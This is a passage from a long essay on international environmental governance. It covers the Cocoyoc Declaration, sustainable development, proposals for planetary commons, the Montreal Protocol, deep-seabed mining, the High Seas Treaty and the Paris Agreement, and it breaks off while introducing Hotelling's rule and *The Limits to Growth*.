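In October 1974, Strong and Gamani Corea, who headed the UN's trade and development body, convened a smaller meeting at Cocoyoc in Mexico. According to Transcend's *The Cocoyoc Declaration* (2010), the meeting's two rapporteurs were Barbara Ward and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung.

*The Cocoyoc Declaration* (United Nations, 1974) combined the physical argument with the reply from Founex. It called basic human needs the "inner limits" and the planet's physical integrity the "outer limits", and held that economic policy had to meet those needs without breaching the outer limits. It accepted that a finite planet could not support endless growth in population and demands, but denied that the hunger of 1974 came from any physical shortage. Grain use per person in North America had risen by 350 pounds since 1965, mostly as meat, to 1,900 pounds a year.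 The increase alone nearly equaled the average Indian's entire annual consumption.

Once the world reaches an outer limit on resource use, poor people can use more only if rich people use less. Like Stevenson, the participants said that a quarter of the world's people had about three quarters of its income. If resource use is proportional to income and the world has reached a limit of 100 units, the rich quarter uses 75 units and everyone else uses 25. If the poorer majority doubled their use to 50, the rich would have to cut theirs by a third, to 50. Even then, the average rich person would use three times as much as the average poor person. If everyone instead cut their use by the same percentage, the ratio would stay at nine to one.

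The Cocoyoc participants accepted this conclusion. They wrote that consumption has "ceilings as well as floors" and asked the rich to adopt more modest habits. They also wanted strong international control of the ocean floor and a tax on the use of areas that no state owns, with the proceeds going to the poorest people in poor countries. They hoped such taxes would eventually replace aid. They made these proposals "in a framework of national sovereignty over natural resources", which left mines and forests to governments.

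Their treatment of markets is less convincing. They blamed the market for waste, but their main example was oil at little more than a dollar a barrel, which had encouraged rich countries to burn it carelessly. This suggests that a higher price would have encouraged restraint. They also welcomed the recent quadrupling of oil prices as a shift of power to the Third World, although it hurt the many poor countries that had to import oil.

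Galtung later recalled that Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, sent a long telegram rejecting the whole declaration. The declaration had no official force, according to an introduction to the Spanish text, *Declaración de Cocoyoc*. In December 1974, the General Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the participants had supported. The charter was not binding, and the United States, Britain and four other Western European countries voted against it.

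### Sustainable development

In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, led by the Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing later generations from meeting theirs. Nearly every government could accept this definition. The last chapter of the commission's report, reproduced by UN Documents, opens with the Earth seen from space as "a small and fragile ball". The commissioners wrote that people were failing to fit their activities into its pattern of clouds, oceans, greenery and soils.

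The Brundtland Commission described Earth as a ball, which unlike a spaceship has no crew, and its view of limits to growth was less rigid than the Cocoyoc Declaration's. It thought that technology and social organisation set the limits, so improving them could make room for more growth. It expected world industrial output to rise five- to tenfold before population stabilised. Rich countries would not have to cap consumption, and poor ones would not have to give up industry. This made agreement easier, but the terms were so vague that a government could call almost any project sustainable if it expected technology to improve.

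At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments signed binding treaties on climate and biodiversity, though neither set a numerical limit on any country's emissions or land use. They failed to agree on a forest treaty, which the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had proposed with support from conservation groups (Merino 2025, *Governing International Commons*). Brazil, Malaysia and Indonesia refused to treat their forests as a "global commons". Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, said the North wanted a say in managing the forests of the poor South "at next to no cost to themselves". The summit instead produced a statement of forest principles whose official title begins with "Non-Legally Binding".

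Mahathir complained about payment as well as sovereignty. In 1979 the Algerian jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui had written that it would not be outrageous to treat the Amazon and Congo forests as a heritage of all humanity if rights and duties were fairly divided, but he thought that in practice poor countries would bear the duties while industrial countries enjoyed the benefits.

International lawyers have since preferred to call such matters a "common concern of humankind", which gives every state an interest in the outcome but no share in the forest. The phrase appears in the preambles of the climate and biodiversity treaties as a reason for countries to cooperate, and does not oblige them to do anything specific.

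### Planetary commons

In January 2024, Rockström, Kotzé and 20 other researchers tried to reopen the question that Rio had left unsettled. Their paper, *The planetary commons*, starts from the places that lawyers already call global commons because they lie outside any state's territory: the high seas and deep seabed, outer space, Antarctica and, less clearly, the atmosphere. They argue that the test should be whether a natural system helps to keep the planet stable, not where it is. Their list therefore includes the Amazon, frozen northern soils and coral reefs, as well as the Congo rainforest and wetlands, which may have no tipping point but still support life elsewhere.

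One proposal calls for a single global institution to oversee the whole Earth system and report on it every year, with separate arrangements for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and individual forests. The UN General Assembly could be the starting point, but the proponents consider its rule of one vote per state outdated and suggest weighted voting or an additional assembly. Weighting votes by population would favour India and China, while weighting them by financial contribution would favour the largest contributors.

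Much of the proposal addresses the complaints made at Founex and Rio. A legally binding scheme would compensate countries that look after a planetary commons, and countries whose emissions damage one from a distance would face strong restrictions. Indigenous peoples would take part in decisions. The researchers also acknowledge the danger of "climate and environmental colonialism" and say southern countries would have to lead the care of commons in their territory.

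The researchers expect states to join voluntarily, however, and as with Barrett's treaties, countries gain by staying out. The largest emitters would have to accept restrictions and pay compensation, and nobody could make them join. The researchers suggest that smaller clubs of willing countries might start without the rest.

Merino's study of the Amazon suggests how host governments might react. In 1978 the Amazon states signed a cooperation treaty, partly to show that they could manage the forest without foreign interference. The organisation they later created to carry it out has no means of enforcing it. When the French president Emmanuel Macron said in 2019 that Brazil could not be allowed to destroy the forest, Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, replied that rich nations had no moral right to talk about it. "You destroyed your own ecosystems," he said. Deforestation in Brazil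 rose by as much as 92 per cent during his government. The eight Amazon states reaffirmed their sovereignty in 2023 while promising to act together to save the forest.

Bolsonaro had a point about Europe's forests, but it did not make clearing the Amazon less harmful. Sovereignty also does not necessarily protect the people who live there. Merino concludes from the Amazon organisation's documents and 63 interviews that governments use sovereignty to promote mining, oil and roads while excluding the claims of the region's nearly 2.2 million Indigenous people. A planetary governing body could overlook them too, so neither defenders of sovereignty nor advocates of planetary governance reliably speak for them.

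Bolsonaro's successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has called the forest a collective responsibility that Brazil protects for everyone and other countries should pay for. In November 2025 Brazil launched a fund to pay tropical countries about four dollars a year for each hectare of forest they keep. It aimed to raise 125 billion dollars, but governments had pledged less than 7 billion by the end of that month's climate summit in Belém. The fund needs no new legal status for forests, which makes it easier to accept than planetary commons, but contributions are voluntary. Researchers also presented planetary boundaries at an official side event in Belém, which the Global Commons Alliance describes in *Justice and Wellbeing within Planetary Boundaries* (2025), but the negotiators did not adopt them as limits.

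### Would a crew tolerate it?

The climate scientist Chris Rapley, a former director of the British Antarctic Survey, used the spaceship comparison in *Why we need to treat Earth like a spaceship* (2026), published in The Conversation that May, soon after four astronauts had flown around the Moon. He points out that no astronaut is known to have tampered with a life-support system, and that none vents oxygen for fun or claims a personal right to produce more carbon dioxide. Yet people, he argues, damage the Earth's life support legally, profitably and usually without embarrassment.

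Rapley blames psychology, arguing that people cling to comforting stories, such as that recycling is enough or that technology will arrive in time, because climate damage is slow, spread out and far away. He thinks a better story would help more than another policy paper, although he also wants carbon taxes. One of his candidates describes the Earth as a pressurised cabin with a single irreplaceable window. A story like this would work only if society enforced it, to the point where people reacted to an executive opening a coal mine as they would to an astronaut reaching for the oxygen valve.

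The claim about astronauts is nearly right, but an episode in 2018 complicates it. The crew of the International Space Station found a small drilled hole in a docked Russian Soyuz capsule. Russian officials raised the possibility of sabotage in orbit, and Russian media later accused an American astronaut, which NASA firmly rejected. Nobody has publicly proved who drilled the hole, so the two governments' dispute over blame remains unsettled, even though the crew had only six members.

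The bigger problem is that astronauts are unlike the population of a planet. In 2025 NASA chose ten from more than 8,000 applicants. It looks for people who cooperate under stress, then trains them for years. Astronauts volunteer and can leave the job. On the space station, the commander may use proportionate physical force when the crew's immediate safety requires it, and controllers on the ground monitor the air supply around the clock. Astronauts' good behaviour in these conditions is weak evidence of what 8 billion unselected people will do.

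The incentives also differ. An astronaut who vented the cabin's oxygen would die with everyone else within minutes and gain nothing. Someone who burns coal, like Hardin's herdsman, gets the benefit while the harm is shared, so sabotage is a poor comparison. A closer one would be an astronaut whose exercise helped him stay healthy but slowly overloaded the system that cleans the air. The crew would probably schedule his exercise rather than react with horror.

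Astronauts each breathe roughly the same amount of oxygen, a little under a kilogram a day. If one of them used nine times as much as the others, the crew would have to argue about fair shares before anyone could call a new demand for air selfish. Gandhi and the Founex experts raised this issue of fair shares, which also applies to Rapley's coal mine. Opening a mine to replace cheap clean power is hard to defend, but the case of a country where many homes have no reliable electricity needs a different answer, perhaps including money for an alternative.

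Rapley recognises part of the difficulty, admitting at the end that Earth has no mission control, "only us". His appeal to social pressure is more promising than Hardin would have allowed, since Ostrom's groups restrained themselves best when they could talk to each other and see what others were doing. But disapproval works only when it comes from people whose opinion matters to the offender. A mining executive may care a lot about what neighbours and customers think but very little about the views of strangers on another continent.

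Science in Parliament's summary for British policymakers left out the essay's points about social enforcement. It presented the essay as a case for cooperation, systems thinking and technological innovation, although Rapley had called the hope that technology would arrive in time a comforting myth.

### From speeches to law

The comparison appeared in speeches, book titles and essays, but negotiators left it out of the Stockholm and Rio Declarations. The Rio Declaration instead calls the Earth "our home", which does not imply central command or rationing.

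The comparison's influence on what governments discussed is easier to see, mainly through Barbara Ward. After writing *Spaceship Earth*, she worked on the book for the Stockholm conference and the declaration at Cocoyoc. Crediting the image with the conferences themselves would go too far, since Sweden had proposed the Stockholm meeting in 1968, when air pollution from abroad was acidifying its lakes. Banerjee and Torgler argue in *From the Global Village to Spaceship Earth* that awe at the sight of the Earth from space becomes politically useful only when people translate it into justice, institutions and collective action. In these debates, the result was usually no more than a conference, a programme with voluntary funding or a statement of principles.

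Governments did accept binding limits elsewhere, most successfully on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but those treaties dealt with particular substances or places and did not depend on comparing humanity to a crew. The poorer countries' objection had more effect on the wording of binding law than the comparison did. The 1992 climate treaty gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities" and obliges the richest to provide new money to help the others, though it does not say how much. These terms are close to what the Founex experts had asked for 21 years earlier.

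## What international rules have achieved

The declarations of Stockholm and Rio left governments largely free to act as they chose. On a few problems, however, governments have accepted binding rules. The results are the best evidence on step 3 of the spaceship argument, the claim that only common rules can prevent shared damage. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments have almost ended the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the Law of the Sea, they created a body to manage mining on the deep seabed, but the United States is now preparing to license mining without it. The High Seas Treaty took effect in January 2026, and its members have not yet held their first conference.

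### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable and non-flammable, and manufacturers once used them in fridges, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

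The original terms of the Montreal Protocol were modest. Industrial countries had to halve their use of five CFCs by 1998 and stop increasing their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Even if countries had met these terms, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising.

The Protocol worked because its members could tighten it easily. For a chemical already on the list, they can bring forward the phase-out through an "adjustment". If they cannot reach consensus, two thirds of them can decide, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member after about six months, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a full amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought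 the date forward to 1996.

Hardin's remedy for pollution needs a majority that can bind a minority. The Protocol's members gave their majority this power by agreeing in advance that they could be outvoted on adjustments. But they have always reached consensus on these, perhaps partly because a vote was possible.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person had ten more years to comply. According to *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, all countries were to have essentially stopped making the two most common CFCs by 2010.

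Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the Protocol. Later they had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and importing fridges and other goods containing CFCs from them. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it obeyed the same limits.

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching factories in poorer ones to other chemicals. Seven developing and seven industrial countries run it. China and India, which had stayed out of the Protocol, joined in 1991 and 1992. In November 2026 members agreed on 695 million dollars for the fund for 2027–29. The Ozone Secretariat, the Protocol's administrative office, counts 360 million of this as new money and the rest as unspent funds.

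### Trade penalties and payments

In the earlier example of 100 countries, each gained 3 units by polluting and bore only 0.1 units of the damage it caused. Each was therefore 2.9 units better off outside a treaty, and any large agreement would fall apart.

Suppose an outsider loses 0.05 units of trade for every country inside the treaty. With 20 members, the loss is 1 unit, and staying out is still better. With 70 members, it is 3.5 units, and joining is better. The loss equals 2.9 at 58 members, so the treaty collapses if it has fewer members than that, and every country wants to be in if it has more.

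To avoid getting stuck below such a point, the Protocol's negotiators agreed that it would take effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt that members will carry out a threat to use them. This threat was believable because members had their own CFC manufacturers, who would be glad to see foreign competitors shut out.

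Payments can also work. A country that stops polluting loses 2.9 but spares the other 99 a total of 9.9. If each of those paid it 0.03, it would receive 2.97, and all 100 countries would end up 0.07 better off. But each of the 99 would rather let the others pay. The Protocol's members have not fully solved this problem. In 2026 the Ozone Secretariat warned that its reserves would fall below the required level by 2031 if members kept paying only three quarters of what they owed.

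### DuPont and the substitutes

About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made roughly a quarter. In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that the chemicals harmed health. It then spent a decade opposing regulation. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when cheap alternatives already existed for that use. World production dipped, then rose again in the 1980s as demand grew for refrigeration, foam and solvents.

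DuPont began looking for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, because regulation seemed unlikely by then and few customers would have paid more for a replacement that did the same job. In September 1986 it publicly supported international limits, and its scientists thought substitutes could be ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop.

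Some critics conclude that DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol because it expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. It probably did expect to, and it could afford to lose CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. But the order of events matters more than DuPont's motive. The replacement for the CFC in fridges cost several times as much, and no company was going to build a factory for it until governments had banned the cheaper chemical or were clearly about to. The availability of cheap substitutes, which some people use to explain the Protocol's success, was therefore partly a result of the Protocol. In 1987 negotiators only had good reason to believe that substitutes were possible.

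### The treaty's own effect

*The increasing threat to stratospheric ozone from dichloromethane* cites an estimate that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013 without the Montreal Protocol. The estimate compares the real world with one in which CFC use kept growing, so it counts every reduction as an effect of the treaty, including those that governments would have made anyway.

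Some countries would probably have cut CFCs without the Montreal Protocol. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of about 1.4 trillion dollars, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country joined in. On those figures, the United States had no reason to free ride. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler examined the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s and argued in 1997 that the Protocol had largely codified reductions that governments were already willing to make.

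Their argument covers only the first few years, when the required cuts were small and rich countries made most of them. It does little to explain how China and India came to give up chemicals that their growing industries would have wanted in huge quantities. The fund and the trade restrictions were probably decisive for those countries, though there is no way to test what would have happened without them.

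A later episode comes closer to testing the rules. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11, once commonly used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using the chemical and said it was cheaper and made better foam.

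Substitutes for CFC-11 had been on sale for about twenty years, but some manufacturers still went back to it when they thought they would not be caught. Cheap alternatives were therefore not enough to end its use. China's government closed down illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed the hole's recovery by well over a decade.

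Rich countries would probably have cut a good deal without a treaty, but the Protocol seems to have made the cuts faster, deeper and nearly universal. Nobody has reliably estimated how much would have happened anyway and how much the Protocol added.

### Recovery and its limits

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it lists, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The chemicals last for decades, so the ozone layer responds slowly. Their levels over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full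 2026 assessment, due at the end of the year, may change these dates.

This year's Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.

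The Protocol has a large gap, however. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that neither assumption held. About 3.6 per cent escapes, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. The official assessment gives 2040. The dates apparently differ because the study defines recovery as the point when chlorine and bromine fall back to their 1980 levels, while ozone itself should thicken sooner as greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere.

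Members also depend on atmospheric measurements, which scientists used to catch the CFC-11 producers. The World Meteorological Organization warns that the ability to track ozone recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their November meeting, members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

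Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main substitutes for CFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed at Kigali, in Rwanda, to cut them as well. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), industrial countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045, and a group of others, which start later, by 85 per cent by 2047. Of the 198 members, 175 have ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat projects that the cuts will avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

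Governments chose to control HFCs under the Montreal Protocol instead of the climate treaties because substitutes existed for many uses and because the Protocol limits production and consumption rather than emissions. Inspectors can count what comes out of a few chemical plants much more easily than what leaks from millions of air conditioners. The approach works less well for HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. Measurements of the air imply far higher emissions of it than countries report, and the members have so far responded by encouraging each other to share data.

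### The seabed as common heritage

Potato-sized lumps rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt cover parts of the deep ocean floor, several kilometres down and far from any coast. On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that nobody should own this seabed. He feared that countries with the right technology would divide it up and put weapons on it. He wanted an international agency to manage it for everyone and use most of the income to help poor countries. He thought the agency could be earning 6 billion dollars a year by 1975.

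Pardo's concern was closer to Henry George's than to Barbara Ward's. He wanted humanity to own the seabed's resources in common. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national control "the common heritage of mankind", with no votes against. The dispute over seabed minerals has mostly been about who gains from them, and environmental harm became central only later.

The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea set detailed rules for treating the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the "common heritage of mankind". A new International Seabed Authority would issue all mining licences there. A company that wanted a site would have to identify two of equal value, and the Authority would keep one for poorer countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Miners could be required to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and the Authority would limit production to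 protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

US President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Convention, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. By the early 1990s, nearly all the countries that had ratified it were developing countries that could not mine the deep sea. Metal prices were low, and market economics had become more popular with governments. In 1994 governments agreed on a revision that dropped the compulsory technology sales and the production limits, ended the Enterprise's guaranteed funding and gave the major industrial countries more power to block decisions. Industrial countries other than the United States then joined. The US government signed the revision, but the Senate has never voted on the Convention.

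The Authority, based in Jamaica, has since issued about thirty exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, so it has had no mining income to share. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. The Authority missed the deadline, and by 2025 about forty governments wanted a ban or a pause, mostly because scientists knew so little about life on the ocean floor.

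It is hard to say whether the regime protected the seabed during those decades. Mining at such depths is expensive, no company has proved the machinery at commercial scale, and mines on land supplied enough metal. Companies might have left the lumps where they were even without rules.

### American licences outside the regime

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relied on a law that Congress passed in 1980, while the Convention was still being negotiated. The Metals Company applied under that law within days, although its subsidiaries already held contracts from the Authority.

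Conservation groups sued in September 2026 after NOAA, which issues the licences, certified the company's exploration application. They complain that the agency had not released the environmental studies or the evidence that the company met the legal requirements (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., says it has cleared an early stage of the same process (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). The Metals Company expects a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its permit to mine (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). At the start of December, then, nobody had permission to mine the international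 seabed commercially.

The United States has also begun leasing seabed in its own waters, which it may do regardless of what the Authority decides. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). A judge had just thrown out the fisheries agency's approval of the sale off American Samoa, so a court may overturn the leases (The Northern Miner, 2026, *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific*).

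American officials argue that a country outside the Convention keeps the old freedom to mine the high seas, just as it can still fish there. Most other governments answer that common heritage now binds everyone, since no country voted against it in 1970 and nearly all have since joined the Convention. Neither side can easily force the other to give way. The Convention gives its members no trade restrictions against outsiders, but it forbids them to recognise title to minerals taken without the Authority's permission. That ban could matter if the miners need customers abroad. The Metals Company has tested its nodules at a smelter in Japan, a Convention member.

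The dispute extends beyond the ocean. US space officials now also deny that space is a common heritage, as Shoshitaishvili and Sideris point out in *The New Planetary Nationalism*.

### The High Seas Treaty

The high seas, the waters beyond any country's control, cover nearly half the planet. Governments finished a treaty to protect wildlife there in 2023, after almost two decades of talks. It entered into force on 17 January 2026 and had 100 members by 23 September, according to *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) by the High Seas Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for the treaty.

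The members' most important new power is to create protected areas. They try to agree by consensus and can otherwise decide by a three-quarters majority. This goes further than Stockholm's voluntary bodies, though a country that objects on certain grounds can exempt itself from a particular area. Countries must also assess the environmental effects of new activities they control on the high seas and publish the results. The country that controls the activity then decides alone whether it goes ahead. The treaty also requires members to share benefits from genes that companies find in marine life, which might be useful in medicines.

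Members of the High Seas Treaty must not undermine the bodies that already regulate fishing, shipping and seabed mining. They can create a protected area, but where a regional fisheries organisation manages fishing there, they may have to ask it to keep trawlers out. Countries outside the treaty do not have to respect the area. The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it.

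The treaty's only practical result so far is its growing membership. No protected area exists under it yet, and members will hold their first conference in January 2027, mostly to discuss the organisation itself. High Seas Alliance's *Resources Archive* lists briefings on where the money will come from, how the secretariat will work and what to do in the meantime. Eleven months is too short a time to call this a failure. Industrial countries took eight years after the Montreal Protocol's adoption to end CFC production, and the protocol initially covered only two groups of chemicals.

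### The Paris Agreement

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target, must submit a new one every five years and must report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. The United States left for the second time in January 2026, and the agreement gave other members no way to penalize it.

Binding targets alone might not have done much better. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set them for industrial countries, but Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

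By 9 November 2026, 163 members had submitted new targets. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, could only urge the others to follow. According to the draft, national plans would hold warming to about 2.6°C if every country carried them out in full, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. The drop is encouraging, but the draft was written by governments with an interest in the agreement looking successful, and an unknown part of the improvement comes from cheaper solar panels and batteries.

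The ozone treaty was negotiated to save the ozone layer, but it has also avoided more global warming than any other treaty because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, according to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020). The COP31 talks ended without agreement on a proposed "pact" (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). A month earlier, the UN Environment Programme had called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable" (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026).

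### What went with success

| | Ozone chemicals | Seabed mining | High seas wildlife | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | About twenty producers at first | A few would-be miners | Fleets and firms from many countries | Almost everyone |
| Substitutes | Yes, at a higher price | Metal from land | Depends on the activity | Good for electricity, poor for some industries |
| Penalty for outsiders | Trade restrictions | No recognition of their minerals | None | None |
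| Money for poorer countries | A fund that pays for the switch | A share of income that does not yet exist | Arrangements still under discussion | Large sums, with disputes over how much |
| Result so far | 99.5 per cent phased out | No commercial mines, and one powerful outsider | No protected areas | Emissions near their highest ever |

These four cases are too few to show how much each feature contributed, especially since the ozone treaty had all the advantages at once. Seabed mining suggests that having only a few companies to regulate is not enough, because a single rich country outside the rules can offer all of them a way around. Trade penalties look more important here than in most accounts of the ozone treaty, which tend to begin with the substitute chemicals.

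CFCs were easier to control than carbon dioxide, mainly because only a handful of chemical plants made them. Fossil fuels are used in nearly every part of an economy. Penalties against a large oil exporter would also hurt the countries imposing them far more than giving up foreign CFCs did.

Other technologies, such as rockets, fall outside existing rules. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that ambitious growth in launches would thin the ozone layer outside the polar regions by about 0.29 per cent, roughly what it has been regaining each decade. Only a few companies and governments launch rockets, which should make launches easy to regulate, but no replacement for the rocket is close, and several of those governments regard launching as a matter of national security.

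Dangerous biological research lacks most of the features that made CFCs controllable. Thousands of laboratories have the basic skills, and a pathogen can do harm without being traded in bulk, so customs officers would have little to stop. The few companies that make DNA to order are the nearest equivalent to the CFC producers.

The ozone treaty could also survive cheating. Some manufacturers broke the rules on CFC-11 for about six years before scientists published the evidence, but later enforcement kept the resulting delay in ozone recovery small. A ban on releasing an engineered pathogen would not leave time to catch violations before they did serious harm.

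## Prices, substitution and invention as the answer to scarcity

Copper has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol, and most economists see no need for one. They expect its price to do the rationing.

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek used tin to illustrate how prices respond to scarcity. People who use tin don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a profitable new use for the metal, because the higher price is enough to make them economise. If Hayek was right, people who have never met can share out much of the planet's resources without a central authority. The objection therefore threatens step 3 of the spaceship argument, the claim that only common rules will work, as well as step 1.

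### How a higher price works

Copper cost about $9,950 a tonne in 2025, and the April edition of the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2026) forecast $12,000 for 2026. If the higher price lasts, builders will use more plastic water pipes, and electricity companies will hang more aluminium cables, which have to be thicker than copper ones but are lighter and cheaper. A scrap dealer who spends $11,000 to recover a tonne of copper from old wiring would have lost money in 2025 but would make a profit at $12,000.

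The same is true of a mining company whose ore costs $11,000 a tonne to work. The industry defines reserves as the part of a deposit that is worth mining at current prices, so the world's reserves grow when the price rises, even if nobody discovers anything. Companies also spend more on exploration, and engineers who can do a job with less copper find more customers.

Factories can cut waste within months, but a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. The price may therefore stay high for years and then collapse when several mines open at about the same time. Still, each response eases the shortage that prompted it. Gazeau's model of the planet leaves out this feedback.

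Careful economists do not claim that substitution and invention can sustain growth forever. One, writing in Resources in the 1970s, accepted that growth must end but saw no global physical limits "within a time frame susceptible to plausible foresight". This position is much harder to refute than a claim that the Earth is infinite.

### Hotelling's rule

The American economist Harold Hotelling asked in 1931 whether private owners would use up minerals too quickly, as conservationists of the time said they would. His answer depends on the net price, the market price minus the cost of extracting one more tonne. According to Hotelling's rule, the net price of an exhaustible resource in a competitive market rises at the rate of interest.

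Suppose a metal sells for $100 a tonne and costs $40 to dig up, so the net price is $60. With interest at 5 per cent, an owner who sells a tonne today and banks the $60 will have $63 in a year. Leaving the tonne in the ground is just as good only if the net price is $63 by then, which means a market price of $103.

If owners expect only $101, they sell now. That pushes today's price down and leaves less for next year. If they expect $110, they hold back, and today's price goes up. The market settles when they have nothing to gain by changing when they sell.

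At this rate the net price doubles in about 14 years, and the market price reaches roughly $159. Suppose a substitute can do the same job for $200. Nobody will pay more than that for the metal, and its price reaches $200 after about 20 years. If the owners have judged correctly, they sell their last tonne at that moment and customers switch to the substitute without a crisis.

If an inventor finds a way to make the substitute for $150, the metal's owners expect to earn less by waiting, so they sell faster and its price falls immediately. A low price may therefore mean that a resource is plentiful, or only that its owners doubt anyone will want it later.

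Hotelling concluded that competitive owners extract resources at the best pace for society, but only under strict conditions. The interest rate has to reflect the weight society gives to the future, and there must be no externalities or gaps in property rights.

His theory also matches actual prices poorly. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, reviewed the evidence on eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1990. None of their inflation-adjusted prices rose unambiguously over the whole period, although zinc's came close. Prices rose sharply after 2001, copper's by an average of 26 per cent a year until 2007, but Livernois thought this was much too fast for the rule to explain.

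Technology accounts for part of the mismatch. Livernois cites an estimate that the cost of finding natural gas rose by 2.7 per cent a year, but would have risen by about 22 per cent a year without new techniques. Companies' costs rise as they use up the easiest deposits, while invention lowers them, and either effect can be larger.

Even the direction of a long price trend can depend on how economists measure inflation. The real price of copper fell between 1870 and 2000 under the standard inflation index, but rose when Peter Svedberg and John Tilton corrected the index for its tendency to overstate inflation. The price record therefore gives little evidence that minerals are running out, but also little support for the idea that owners are carefully saving them for later generations.

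### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a short book based on a computer model called World3. Donella and Dennis Meadows led the work for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, scientists and officials. World3 simulates population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, and a change in one affects the others, often after a long delay.

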